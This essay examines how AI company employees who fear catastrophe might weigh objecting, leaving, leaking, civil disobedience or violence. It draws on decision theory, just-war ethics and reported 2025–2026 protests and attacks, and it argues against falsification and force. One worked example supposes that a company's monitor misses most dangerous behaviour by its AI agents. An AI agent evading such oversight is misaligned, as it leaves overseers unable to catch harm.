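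The unilateralist's curse applies to AI companies as well as to their employees. If five companies could build superintelligence and four decide it is too dangerous, the fifth can still build it. Armstrong (2016) argues in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that large technology companies should take the curse into account before releasing something that regulators couldn't easily reverse. So an employee whose manager cites the curse as a reason to keep quiet can fairly ask whether the company has applied it to its own plans.

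The unilateralist's curse works in reverse when any one person can block something good. In Norse myth, the god Baldr could return from the underworld only if everything in the world wept for him, and one giantess refused. A pause that every leading AI company must agree to could fail the same way if one of them underestimates its value.

### Deferring to other people

The simplest remedy Bostrom and colleagues propose is to share evidence and reasoning before acting. This often works inside a company, but someone thinking of disclosing a secret can't always consult others first.

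A person who can't consult anyone can still consider what it would mean if they were the only one in favour. In one of the paper's models, acts are as likely to be good as bad, and people's errors are about as large as the real differences between acts. If only one person could take an act, they should go ahead if they estimate its value to be above zero. If two people could take it, each should require an estimate of at least 0.54 standard deviations above zero, and if four could, a full standard deviation. An employee who is one of 1,000 people able to take the act should require an even higher estimate.

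The remaining remedy is to let the group decide, which "The Unilateralist's Curse" sums up as "comply in action, defy in thought." People can follow existing laws, hold a vote, or imagine how a vote would go. Even a rule that only the tallest person may decide would remove the curse, because the group would then depend on one person's estimate instead of the most extreme one. In 1974, American microbiologists similarly agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety together. They kept to the moratorium until the Asilomar conference the following February, where participants agreed on guidelines for resuming.

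Deference can also silence a minority that is right. In 1971, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Most people with access to them would presumably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues concede that universal conformity might not have made history go better, but they reply that people may remember the successful mavericks and forget the harmful ones, and that Ellsberg might have won a vote that included outsiders.

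*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends dissent with the examples of Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery, and Ignaz Semmelweis, whose fellow doctors rejected his evidence that handwashing would save mothers' lives. It argues that loyalty, conformity and punishment already discourage dissent, so another rule against it would mostly slow progress. A commenter replies that the past is a poor guide because technology increasingly lets one person do something global and irreversible. That seems right about publishing a dangerous secret, but much less so about telling colleagues that a project is too risky.

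A vote of AI company staff would also be skewed. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among people able to do something leaves out those who never acquired the ability because they thought doing it was a bad idea. Many people who think superintelligence is too dangerous to build have never joined an AI company, or have left one, and those who remain often own shares. An employee should therefore consider what informed outsiders would say. It is better to ask a few of them, including some who usually disagree with the employee, than to guess, because people easily imagine that others share their views.

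### Why the best option tends to disappoint

An employee choosing alone among several acts has a related problem. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that if someone estimates the value of each option and picks the highest, the result will on average be worse than they expected, even if none of the estimates is biased. This is because picking the highest estimate favours options whose value they have overestimated.

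Suppose three options are all really worth zero, and the errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates will average 0.85, so someone who picks that option will be disappointed by 0.85 on average. With ten options the average disappointment is about 1.5, and with thirty it is about 2. It is smaller when some options really are much better than others. According to a correction that Smith and Winkler published in 2007, if the true values of three options are one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is 0.54 and the person picks the best option 73% of the time. If they are three standard deviations apart, the average disappointment is 0.07 and the person picks the best option 98% of the time.

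A reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (Muehlhauser, 2011) illustrated the danger with boxes of gold coins. One box is accurately labeled 50. Nine others each contain 45 coins but have unreliable labels, the highest of which is 60. Someone who trusts the highest label therefore gets 45 coins instead of 50.

The effects of drastic acts are especially hard to estimate. Many people know what usually happens after an engineer sends a critical memo, but hardly anyone knows what would happen if an employee published an AI company's internal documents. Estimates of the effects of publishing are therefore likely to be further off, whether too high or too low. If publishing ranks first among someone's options, a likely reason is that they have overestimated how well it would turn out.

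Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior expectation, and to trust the less reliable estimates less. Suppose acts of this kind do no good on average, with a standard deviation of 500 lives either way. An employee estimates that joining an outside evaluator would save 500 lives, with a typical error of 250, and that publishing the documents would save 2,000, with a typical error of 3,000. With normally distributed errors, the adjusted estimate is

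estimate × 500² / (500² + error²)

This gives 400 lives for joining the evaluator and 54 for publishing. Several of Muehlhauser's readers objected that nobody knows which prior to use and that the adjustment often leaves the ranking unchanged. Both objections are fair, and the 500 is invented. But when a drastic act is ahead only because of a very uncertain estimate, most reasonable priors will lower that estimate.

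### Reversible steps first

Objecting to a plan is easier to undo than publishing a document. An employee who later learns that the plan is safe can apologise for objecting, but can't make people forget what they have read. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that this difference matters even to someone who isn't averse to risk. If better information is coming, keeping the choice open is valuable because the employee can use that information to decide, which an irreversible act would prevent.

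For example, a researcher suspects that the system monitoring her company's AI agents misses most of their dangerous behaviour. Suppose giving documents about the system to a newspaper would have a value of 100 if she is right and −40 if she is wrong, since in that case it would expose security details without any benefit. In six months, an outside evaluator will find out whether she is right. If she waits for the result, she will disclose only if the system is faulty, but the disclosure may do less good by then.

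| Her credence that the system is faulty | Value of disclosing now | Value of waiting, if delay does no harm | Share of the benefit she can afford to lose by waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −12 | 20 | Nearly all |
| 40% | 16 | 40 | 60% |
| 60% | 44 | 60 | 27% |
| 80% | 72 | 80 | 10% |

If she is 40% confident that the fault is real, disclosing now is better than never disclosing, but waiting is better still unless the delay would lose more than 60% of the benefit. At 80%, she has much less to learn by waiting, so even a modest loss from delay is a reason to disclose now. Confidence therefore matters, as the simple view says, but the relevant confidence is in a particular fault rather than in catastrophe.

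Waiting makes sense only if something will happen in the meantime that could change the decision. If the evaluator never gets access, she will learn nothing by waiting six months. Waiting can also remove options. The company might start using the agents to train their successors, or move her to a team where she no longer sees the results. And stopping work later won't undo the work she does while she waits. So she should decide now what she is waiting for and when she will stop waiting.

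Meanwhile she can take the steps that close off the fewest options, such as asking for the test data, putting her concern in writing and getting legal advice. Quitting is only partly reversible, because she can find another job but may never get back the access that would have let her find out whether she was right.

### When equally informed colleagues disagree

Suppose one researcher puts the chance of catastrophe at 50%, and an equally clever colleague who has seen the same evidence puts it at 5%. Philosophers who hold a *conciliatory* view think that both should move their estimates towards each other. David Christensen compares such cases to two friends who split a restaurant bill in their heads and get $43 and $45. Neither has more reason to trust their own arithmetic than the other's, so each should become much less confident in their answer.

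On a *steadfast* view, a person may sometimes keep their original opinion despite a disagreement. Thomas Kelly argued in 2005 that what someone should believe depends on what the evidence supports. If the first researcher reasoned well and her colleague reasoned badly, his mistake doesn't make her argument worse. But the colleague can also believe that he reasoned well and she reasoned badly. Conciliatory views have a problem too, because many capable philosophers reject them, and a conciliatory philosopher ought to move towards that opinion.

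Researchers start from very different assumptions about how technology develops, and those differences may remain however much test data they share. A theorem by Robert Aumann seems to favour conciliation, but it applies only to perfectly rational people who start with the same probabilities. As Bostrom and colleagues explain, such people can't go on disagreeing once each one's current probability is common knowledge between them.

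Even the conciliatory view doesn't determine a single number. The ordinary average of 50% and 5% is 27.5%. Averaging the odds instead, by taking the geometric mean of 1 to 1 and 1 to 19, gives about 19%. Either way, the worried researcher has to lower her estimate substantially and her colleague has to raise theirs substantially. People who recommend humility to the worried tend to leave out the colleague's adjustment.

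The bill example is a good model when two people have worked through the same evidence and neither can find the other's mistake, but not when the colleague hasn't thought much about the question or would lose a lot of money by changing his mind. Agreement needs checking too. If two forecasters who usually disagree both say 20%, that is better evidence than ten colleagues who all got the number from the same talk.

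Coxon told an interviewer, in a piece that The Bhutanese printed, that he had discussed leaving with many of his colleagues and that they broadly agreed the industry's course was very risky. Their disagreement about leaving therefore gave him little reason to lower his estimate of the risk. It gave him some reason to doubt that leaving would help, if they had thought about that question as carefully as he had.

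### Rules for when reasoning goes wrong

All these corrections assume that the person making them is reasoning clearly. For people who can't count on that, *Ethical Injunctions* (Yudkowsky 2008) recommends following rules against certain acts even when breaking them seems right, because they are more likely to be mistaken than to have found a real exception.

Suppose an employee is thinking of faking a test result to force a pause. Suppose also that faking a result is for the best in one of every 1,000 cases where someone considers it, and that people always recognise that case but wrongly reach the same conclusion in 2% of the other 999. They will be wrong about 20 times for each time they are right, so the conclusion "I should fake this result" is correct less than 5% of the time. If a greater danger doubled the number of cases where faking is right, but fear also doubled the rate of mistakes,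 that percentage would hardly change.

Yudkowsky gives two reasons to expect mistakes. First, people's minds evolved to find noble reasons for what benefits them, which he calls running on "corrupted hardware". Second, some acts, such as deceiving people for their own good, occasionally go disastrously wrong in ways the person never considered. He compares these acts to lottery tickets because some turn out well, but nobody can know in advance that theirs will.

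Yudkowsky argues that even a clever person who allows for both problems and recalculates is relying on the same unreliable mind, and that the moment of temptation is the worst time to decide whether one has outgrown a rule. He also notes that people who reason their way out of their ethics nearly always end up with looser rules. AI companies and their staff can usefully test their own reasoning by checking whether it does the same. The belief Coxon described at Anthropic, that it must build superintelligence because nobody else will act responsibly, could be true, but it is the kind of conclusion that staff following a rule of this sort would distrust.

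Yudkowsky doesn't claim that such rules can be absolute. In 1944 Norwegian saboteurs sank a ferry carrying heavy water for the German atomic programme, killing 18 people. They had decided not to warn a watchman who had helped them. Yudkowsky thinks Germany very likely wouldn't have got the bomb anyway, but he still can't bring himself to criticise the saboteurs. A rule with exceptions like this is harder to follow, so it should cover only a few acts, and the employee should choose those acts while calm.

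### The case against caution

Most of the advice so far would make a worried employee do less, but defenders of precaution think that uncertainty about a disaster is a reason to do more. The 1992 Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement on the environment, contains a mild version of the *precautionary principle*. Under this version, where damage could be serious or irreversible, governments shouldn't put off cost-effective measures just because they lack full scientific certainty. Applied to AI, this supports objecting to a dangerous training run even without proof that it will kill anyone.

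Stronger versions of the precautionary principle forbid any activity that might cause a catastrophe until its backers show that it is safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that they forbid too much, because inaction has dangers too. Such a rule would stop a company from building superintelligence, but it might also stop an employee from publishing the training method, and would stop a government from blocking a technology that might prevent another catastrophe.

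The philosopher Stephen Gardiner avoids this by limiting the principle. He says people should choose the option with the least bad worst case only if they have no reliable probabilities, care little about gaining more than the safe option would give them, and face outcomes they can't accept. AI fits the first and third conditions well. Whether it fits the second depends on who is choosing, since a dying person has far more to gain from superintelligence than a healthy one.

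Armstrong's essay gives some support for precaution. He thinks society often handles the unilateralist's curse without anyone noticing, as when years of drug trials reveal that a researcher was too optimistic about a new molecule. He says the curse is most dangerous where such protections are missing, as with unlikely disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and in 2016 he put future AI in all three groups. So the executive approving the next model, rather than the engineer who complains about it, may be the person who most needs to slow down and distrust their own judgment.

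People in comfortable jobs are also more often tempted to underreact than to overreact. Coxon said that fatalism kept his colleagues working, and that it took him time to absorb emotionally that the whole thing might go wrong. If each of them takes the others' staying as a sign that staying is reasonable, hundreds of people can go along with something most of them would vote against. Imagining a vote then fails as a remedy, because nobody knows how the others would vote. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) attributes the reach of Coxon's post to the colleagues who confirmed it, and borrows Mowshowitz's term *preference cascade* for the way one person's candour makes it easier for others to admit what they already thought.

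Five days after the post, Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. But as paddo notes, Amodei's essay on pacing AI, published the day before, did not propose to halt training. Unless he has strong evidence that Anthropic makes everyone safer, not proposing a halt looks more like underreaction than prudence.

### Deciding in advance

A written plan can guard against both errors. Dana, a hypothetical engineer who tests models at an AI company, thinks there is a 15% chance of catastrophe within ten years. On a quiet weekend, she writes down what would make her object, leave or speak out, and gives a copy to a friend outside the industry.

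| Evidence | What she will do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| The company skips a required safety test | Object in writing to her manager and the safety committee | One week |
| It skips another, or ignores her objection | Leave for a job that doesn't involve building frontier models | Two months |
| It tells the public that it ran a test it had skipped | Take legal advice and report it to a regulator; warn publicly if that fails and the law allows it | One month to report |
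| It runs every test for a year, and delays a release because of one | Lower her estimate of the danger from this company and stay | Next January |

None of the entries depends on her estimate reaching a number such as 30%, because her estimate could jump after a frightening post or sink after a good week with her team, whereas other people can check whether the company ran a test. She also writes that, however frightened she becomes, she won't falsify a result or publish anything that would help someone build a more dangerous model.

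She chose the tests because they would tell her a lot. In January she thinks there is a 30% chance that the company is careless about safety. A careless company, she guesses, would skip a test in any given half-year with a probability of 60%, and a careful one with a probability of 10%. If it skips one, her credence that it is careless should rise to

(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 72%

A second skipped test in the next half-year would raise her credence to 94%. If the company had instead run every test in the first half-year, her credence would have fallen to 16%.

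In May the company skips a test. Dana's manager says the software was broken, which is true, and she is tempted to let it go. But her plan allows changes only after a month's wait and a talk with her friend, so she objects that week, and the committee promises a repair. In October the company releases another model without the test because the software is still broken. The 94% is now too high, since she had treated the two failures as independent and they have the same cause. But a careful company would probably have fixed the software in five months. She talks it over with her friend, who can't think of an explanation that Dana would have accepted in January.

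Her deadline for leaving is in December, but a large block of her shares vests in February. She foresaw this when she wrote the plan, and added a line saying that she would not move a deadline because of a vesting date.

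## Breaking the law and using force

Nothing in Dana's plan involves breaking the law. Some critics would take that as proof that she doesn't believe her own estimate. Goedecke describes people who dismissed Coxon's warning by saying that anyone who really believed it would "be bombing datacenters instead of posting on Twitter". Others draw the opposite lesson from the same idea, as in the title of an April 2026 essay, *The Rational Conclusion of Doomerism Is Violence*.

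### The argument from inaction

Spelled out, the taunt is an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Anyone who believes that AI will probably kill everyone must think that violence against AI companies is justified.
2. People who think violence is justified will use it, or at least support it.
3. The people who warn about extinction do neither.
4. So they don't believe what they say.

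These people do largely reject violence, and believing that a catastrophe is likely is a poor predictor of violence. During the Cold War, many people who expected a nuclear war marched, wrote to newspapers or did nothing. In 2007 the novelist John Lanchester found it strange that climate activists had never turned to terrorism, given what they thought was at stake. Many of the AI researchers Grace surveyed take the risk of extinction seriously, and no AI researcher is known to have attacked a company over it.

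The first premise is the most extreme form of the simple view, and people who use the taunt rarely state it. The premise is also dangerous to tell frightened people, because anyone who accepts it and already expects AI to cause human extinction will conclude that they ought to attack someone.

### Civil disobedience

Most philosophical discussion of principled lawbreaking starts from John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he argues that civil disobedience must be public and nonviolent because it appeals to the majority's sense of justice. Protesters also accept arrest, to show that they respect the legal system as a whole. Rawls thinks people in a nearly just society may do this if they are opposing a substantial and clear injustice and have already tried normal political appeals in good faith. Groups with equally strong complaints should coordinate so that they don't all break the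 law at once and weaken respect for it. The protest should also be sensibly designed to work.

Rawls treats the protest as an appeal to other people, so they have to be able to see the injustice. He doesn't mention a probability. By his standard, a protester who is 90% sure of extinction, for reasons that most people reject, is in a weaker position than one who puts it at 5% and points out that companies are exposing everyone to a danger their own staff describe. Rawls was thinking mainly of violations of basic liberties, such as denying a minority the vote. It is debatable whether risking people's lives without their consent belongs in the same category, but it seems at least as serious.

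Whether protesters can say they have tried lawful appeals without success depends on when they act. In September 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill to regulate the most powerful AI models, so someone who blocked an AI company's door that winter could say that normal politics had failed. That was harder to say a year later, after he signed SB 53, another AI safety bill. Rawls allows that in extreme cases people needn't try lawful means first. Someone highly confident that AI will cause extinction within months could appeal to this exception, so both confidence and timing matter here.

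Kimberley Brownlee's *Conscience and Conviction* (2012) defines civil disobedience more broadly, as deliberate lawbreaking that communicates a sincere and serious conviction. Protesters don't have to announce it beforehand or welcome punishment, and using some force doesn't automatically disqualify them. But they must judge themselves by the standard they apply to others, bear some risk for their conviction, and try to engage with people who disagree. Brownlee argues that such people have a moral right to civil disobedience even if they are mistaken about the issue, though having that right doesn't make the act justified. Someone who puts the risk from AI at 5% could qualify if they sincerely find that risk intolerable. An engineer who blockaded the company's office but kept training its models would not, because they would be exempting themselves from the standard they apply to others.

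Candice Delmas argues in *A Duty to Resist* (2018) that people sometimes have a duty to break the law, and that even covert or evasive lawbreaking can be justified. One common argument for obeying the law is that everyone has a duty to help rescue people from serious danger when the burden is reasonable, and a working legal system keeps people safe. Delmas replies that when a policy itself puts people in danger, the same duty supports resisting it. One of her examples is the movement that smuggled Central American refugees into the United States in the 1980s.

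Her account requires the most confidence in the danger, because a duty to rescue depends on someone needing rescue. The smugglers could meet the refugees, but an employee who acts covertly against an AI company has only an estimate of the danger. The unilateralist's curse is strongest in this case because nobody else can correct that estimate before the employee acts.

### Hunger strikes and blockades

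Some of the most demanding protests at AI companies have been legal. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, a cofounder of Stop AI, was on hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters. He wanted Dario Amodei to meet him, acknowledge the risk of extinction and call for an end to AI development. He stopped after 30 days with no reply, saying his body was beginning to shut down, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026). That month Michael Trazzi and Denys Sheremet also fasted outside Google DeepMind in London. They asked its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to say he would halt development if the other companies did.

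Hunger strikers mainly harm themselves, so they don't owe anyone much proof that AI is dangerous. But they also put pressure on an executive who may feel responsible if they die. That pressure is easier to defend when they demand a meeting than when they demand the end of an industry.

Blocking an office's doors is illegal, even when protesting on the sidewalk outside is allowed. On 22 February 2025, members of Stop AI chained the front doors of an OpenAI office shut and sat down in front of them. Police told them they could keep protesting if they moved to the public sidewalk, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors*. The protesters refused, and officers cited them and cut the chain. The office was closed that Saturday, according to KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist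 Group's Criminal Trial*, so the blockade can't have stopped much work.

The protesters never denied what they had done, and they wanted a jury to hear about extinction. One of them, the retired computer science teacher Wynd Kaufmyn, told reporters that she saw a credible risk of extinction within one to three years. "Imagine if you believed that, as I do," she said, and asked what they would do. She herself had sat in front of a door and waited for the police, which is far from what the taunt would lead one to expect.

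Kaufmyn's lawyer planned to argue necessity, a defence that excuses a crime committed to prevent a greater harm. In California, the defendant must have acted in an emergency, with no adequate legal alternative, and without creating a greater danger than the one she was trying to avoid. She must have believed that the act was necessary, a reasonable person would have to believe it too, and she must not have contributed substantially to the emergency. A high credence in extinction helps to show what she believed, but it does little to establish the other requirements. Anyone who could have protested legally on the sidewalk a few feet away would have difficulty claiming that she had no legal alternative. An AI engineer who had spent several years training the models might also have difficulty showing that she had not contributed substantially to the emergency.

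The Berkeley AI researcher Stuart Russell testified as an expert witness, but the jury convicted Kaufmyn on all four counts. Jurors weren't persuaded that the fear of superintelligence justified breaking the law, according to ynet's *הראשונה בעולם* (2026). The judge later dismissed the charge of interfering with a business because of free speech concerns, as Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reports. He sentenced her to 14 days in jail, seven of which she would serve, and ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) calls her the first person believed to have gone to jail for an anti-AI protest. Reichstadter had been in the county jail the previous December, accused of breaking a court order to stay away from OpenAI, but he was awaiting trial.

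The political scientist Markus Holdo (2026) defends Kaufmyn in *Can AI tolerate a disruptive democracy?*, arguing that citizens have both a right and a responsibility to disrupt dangerous policies. He cites Clarissa Hayward's view that disruption makes people face what they have avoided knowing, and quotes Max Tegmark, who found it farcical that Kaufmyn went to jail while executives who say their products may cause extinction did not. The district attorney said the verdict rejected the idea that protesters may endanger public safety as a means to an end. A chained door could trap someone in a fire, but the office was closed, so the danger was slight.

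The blockade got little news coverage until it led to a jail sentence. Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet at Stop AI's press conference before the trial, but newspapers as far away as Israel covered the sentence. Kaufmyn has since turned to City Hall because she thinks legislators are the ones who need to stop the companies.

Others who have broken the law had different worries. In August 2026 police removed 13 students from OpenAI's Washington office after a two-hour occupation (Wilkins, 2026, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*). The students' concerns included jobs, water use and political influence (Khan, 2026, *AI Safety Protester Jailed*).

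The campaign group PauseAI keeps to lawful protest. Both of Stop AI's founders used to be involved, but Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American organisation, told Fortune that she "kicked them out" because they wanted to break the law (Goldman, 2026, *Pause AI and Stop AI*). Employees have even more reason than Elmore's volunteers to stay within the law. Reichstadter went without food for a month without a reply from Amodei, while an Anthropic employee can object to a training run in a meeting. An employee who hasn't raised objections internally can hardly say that lawful appeals have failed.

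### Damaging property

The best-known recent argument for destroying property comes from climate politics. In *How to Blow Up a Pipeline* (2021), Andreas Malm starts from Lanchester's puzzle about why climate activists are so peaceful, and concludes that some of them should sabotage the machines that cause climate change. He argues that fossil fuels are already killing people, and that decades of marches and petitions haven't stopped companies from investing in them. He rules out hurting people, but considers damaging property far less serious because property can't suffer. He also thinks peaceful campaigners give a selective history of their predecessors. The British suffragettes broke windows and burned empty buildings, and Malm believes militants like them made moderates seem worth negotiating with.

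Malm's critics doubt that force helped past movements succeed. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 and found that 53% of the nonviolent ones succeeded, against 26% of the violent ones. Malm replies that many of the supposedly peaceful successes had a violent fringe. The campaigns Chenoweth and Stephan studied were attempts to overthrow governments, end occupations or win independence, so the figures may be a poor guide to campaigns for a policy change. Omar Wasow studied a closer case and found that violent protests in the 1960s pushed white American voters towards the Republicans and probably decided the 1968 election.

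Some evidence supports Malm. In experiments by Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg (2022), people who read about a radical group that used tactics such as property destruction became more supportive of a moderate group in the same movement. But the participants could easily tell the two groups apart, and the public may find that harder with organisations called Pause AI and Stop AI.

Even if Malm is right about the climate, his argument doesn't apply well to AI. Scientists can measure warming and count deaths from heat, while the probability of an AI catastrophe is a personal judgement. Preventing a tonne of emissions reduces the damage slightly whatever anyone else does, but the danger from superintelligence comes from whichever developer builds it first, so setting back one company might only give the lead to a less careful one.

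*Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* points out that an attack on computing infrastructure could kill patients who have nothing to do with AI development, because hospitals and emergency services rely on shared cloud providers and data centres. It also predicts that AI companies would shut anyone sympathetic to safety concerns out of positions of influence, and employees who had stayed to reduce the risk would then lose their reason for staying.

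Courts are unlikely to accept a good cause as an excuse. In October 2023, two Just Stop Oil supporters sprayed washable orange paint on the Radcliffe Camera, a historic library building in Oxford. Before their trial, the judge ruled out the defences that the protest was proportionate and that they believed the owner would have consented (Just Stop Oil, 2026). They got suspended sentences. Courts would punish serious damage to a data centre far more harshly.

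### What would justify force against a person?

Violence needs a much stronger justification, and philosophers have worked out in some detail what it would have to include. Their standard case is an attacker with a knife. His victim may injure him if he is *liable* to that harm, meaning that he has lost his usual right against it by what he is doing. The force also has to be necessary, proportionate to the harm it prevents, and reasonably likely to work. Even complete certainty that AI will kill everyone would leave most of this open:

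| Condition | What certainty of catastrophe would establish | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | That the work threatens people | Whether this person has lost the right not to be harmed |
| Necessity | That somebody should act | Whether less harmful means would do as well or better |
| Proportionality | That an enormous amount is at stake | How much of the danger an attack would remove, and who else it would hurt |
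| Prospect of success | Nothing | Whether the work would go on elsewhere |

In *Killing in War* (2009), Jeff McMahan argues that people are liable to defensive harm if they are morally responsible for an unjust threat. He applies this even to a careful driver whose well-maintained car suddenly veers towards a pedestrian. The driver chose to drive, knowing that cars occasionally do this, so if either the driver or the pedestrian has to be harmed, it should be the driver. The argument is harder to apply to an AI engineer who has heard the warnings and carries on, though she may seem more responsible than the driver. The car is about to hit someone, and stopping the driver saves them, whereas the engineer is one of thousands of people contributing to a danger that may never materialise, and harming her wouldn't remove it.

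In *Defensive Killing* (2014), Helen Frowe argues that, roughly, people become liable to defensive harm if they intentionally pass up a reasonable opportunity to avoid contributing to an unjust threat. She accepts that this can include some civilians who contribute to an unjust war. But an employee who reasonably believes that her work makes a catastrophe less likely hasn't knowingly passed up such an opportunity. Informed people disagree about whether particular companies add to the danger, so many employees could reasonably believe this, and an outsider couldn't tell which ones do.

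In 2010, Seth Lazar raised a dilemma for McMahan's view. If a small amount of responsibility makes someone liable, then in an unjust war many ordinary taxpayers are liable along with the soldiers. If it takes a lot of responsibility, many of the soldiers aren't liable either. Applied to AI, the lower standard would cover the companies' shareholders, their chip suppliers and everyone who pays for a chatbot, which is absurd. The higher standard would exclude nearly all the staff. An employee can therefore be complicit in her company's wrongdoing, and deserve criticism for it, without being liable to violence. Like the observer deciding whether to shoot the skier, a person who attacks her on a guess about her responsibility also risks harming someone innocent.

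In a 2012 article on necessity, Lazar argues that a more harmful defence is necessary only if it reduces the risk to the victims enough, compared with a gentler one, to justify the extra harm. Someone defending violence would therefore have to show that it offers much better protection than lawful means such as petitions, legislation and the staff pressure that has already had some effect at OpenAI, not just that those means may fail.

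The hardest condition to meet is a prospect of success. An attack on one company leaves rivals in several countries working with much the same knowledge. Violence would also make a treaty between governments less likely, because politicians don't want to look as if they are rewarding terrorists. This weakens the argument that violence only has to slow development until governments can agree on one.

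Suppose catastrophe is certain unless governments agree on a treaty, and that the chance of one is 5%. An attack delays one company slightly, which has a 1-in-100,000 chance of making the difference, but it lowers the chance of a treaty from 5% to 4.99%. Overall, the attack reduces humanity's chance of survival by 9 in 100,000:

0.00009 × 8,000,000,000 = 720,000

So the attack leads to an expected loss of 720,000 lives, before counting anyone it injures directly. These probabilities are invented, but a higher credence in catastrophe couldn't justify the attack, because the credence in this example is already 100%. Even if the chances were more favourable, the attack would still fail the tests of liability and necessity.

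A real employee who became convinced that only force could stop someone from killing everyone would almost certainly be mistaken, and Yudkowsky's rules against certain acts are meant for this sort of case. Force can pass every test in an invented case. For example, a lone scientist is about to press a button that will certainly kill everyone, nobody else could ever build the machine, and only force will stop him. Many people would say that force is permissible there, but the story stipulates who is responsible, that force will work and that nothing else will. A real employee would also have options that the story leaves out, such as going to colleagues in the same building who have the authority to stop a training run.

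### Yudkowsky on violence and treaties

A high estimate of the risk doesn't necessarily lead to support for violence. Eliezer Yudkowsky puts the risk above 95%, yet he argues against violence in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, which he published three days after the April attack on the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He argues that stopping one company, one researcher or even one country's data centres wouldn't change where the world is heading, because the others would continue. He thinks only an international treaty restricting the specialised chips that advanced AI needs could work, and individuals can't create one by force.

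Critics often accuse Eliezer Yudkowsky of inconsistency because he wrote in a 2023 *Time* article that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He was proposing that states enforce an international agreement. He later replied to the criticism that George Orwell and Robert Heinlein had taught him to acknowledge that politics rests on force. Every law ultimately depends on police. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* distinguishes morally between force that a state uses under law and other violence.

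That line is sensible. People can find out what a law requires and avoid the penalty by obeying it, and a government can hear evidence first and answer to voters or courts afterwards. A treaty could also bind every developer at once, which no attacker can do. But any force states use must still be necessary and proportionate. Governments rarely go to war over breaches of arms treaties, and bombing a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons might itself cause a catastrophe. *Terrorism is bad actually* notes that there is no world police force, so agreements between countries ultimately depend on the countries' own power, though since the Second World War they have relied increasingly on sanctions and economic pressure.

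Some of Yudkowsky's readers ask what people should do if governments refuse to act. Even the complete failure of lawful efforts wouldn't make violence effective, because governments that won't restrict AI will protect it, and defeating the American and Chinese states by force is much harder than persuading a legislature.

### The attacks of 2025 and 2026

At about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, someone threw an incendiary device at Altman's home in San Francisco and set an outside gate on fire. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, 20, who had allegedly gone on to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. He had written about "our impending extinction", according to court documents cited in *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026). Prosecutors charged him with attempted murder and attempted arson, and he has pleaded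 not guilty.

Two days later police arrested two people over a shooting near Altman's home, though Fortune (2026) reported that it wasn't clear whether he was the target. Earlier that month someone had shot into the home of an Indianapolis councillor who supported a new data centre (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). On 15 April a man followed an employee into Anthropic's lobby and told a guard that one of the company's executives was going to be killed (Ellis, Elinson and Li, *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives*, 2026). GNET (2026), a research network that studies extremism and technology, sees the attack on Altman's home as part of several years of escalating anti-technology violence, most of which attracted little notice.

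Groups that campaign about AI risk condemned the attack immediately. The head of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, called it "despicable and utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026). PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says that the suspect had posted 34 messages on its public chat server over two years, that he had no role in the group, and that moderators had warned him about one ambiguous message. Stop AI said that he had once asked on its forum, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" and that he stopped posting after moderators told him it would.

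Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has long criticised these groups, told Goldman that they share the blame, because constant talk of extinction can radicalise young and anxious people even if nobody recommends violence. This is plausible for a few people, and anyone who warns a large audience should keep it in mind. But the same argument would apply equally to AI executives. In 2015 Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, according to Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*. After the attack he asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". This kind of anger also has other motives. In *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, Mowshowitz found the most frightening reaction in an Instagram comment section, where members of the public cheered the attack for reasons unrelated to extinction.

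PauseAI argues that peaceful groups make violence less likely, because without them frightened people would be alone, with nobody urging restraint. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, told Goldman that the Luddites, textile workers who opposed new machinery in the nineteenth century, turned to violence after people ignored their concerns. Neither claim is easy to test. If they are right, companies should be careful how they treat peaceful critics. In September 2026 Krištopaitytė reported that Anthropic was developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists. Anthropic has good reason to look out for threats to its staff, but lawful protesters who learn they are being tracked may become less willing to talk to it.

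A campaign group can easily condemn an attack after it happens, so Stop AI's actions in November 2025 are better evidence of its commitment to nonviolence. Sam Kirchner, who had founded the group with Reichstadter, allegedly assaulted another member during a dispute in which he reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence. Other members feared that he might get a weapon and use it against AI company employees. When they found his home unlocked and empty, they notified security staff at the major AI companies and warned the public, according to a statement reproduced in *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*. OpenAI told employees at its headquarters to shelter in place that day, after callers told police that Kirchner had threatened to murder people at its offices. He was still missing the following spring.

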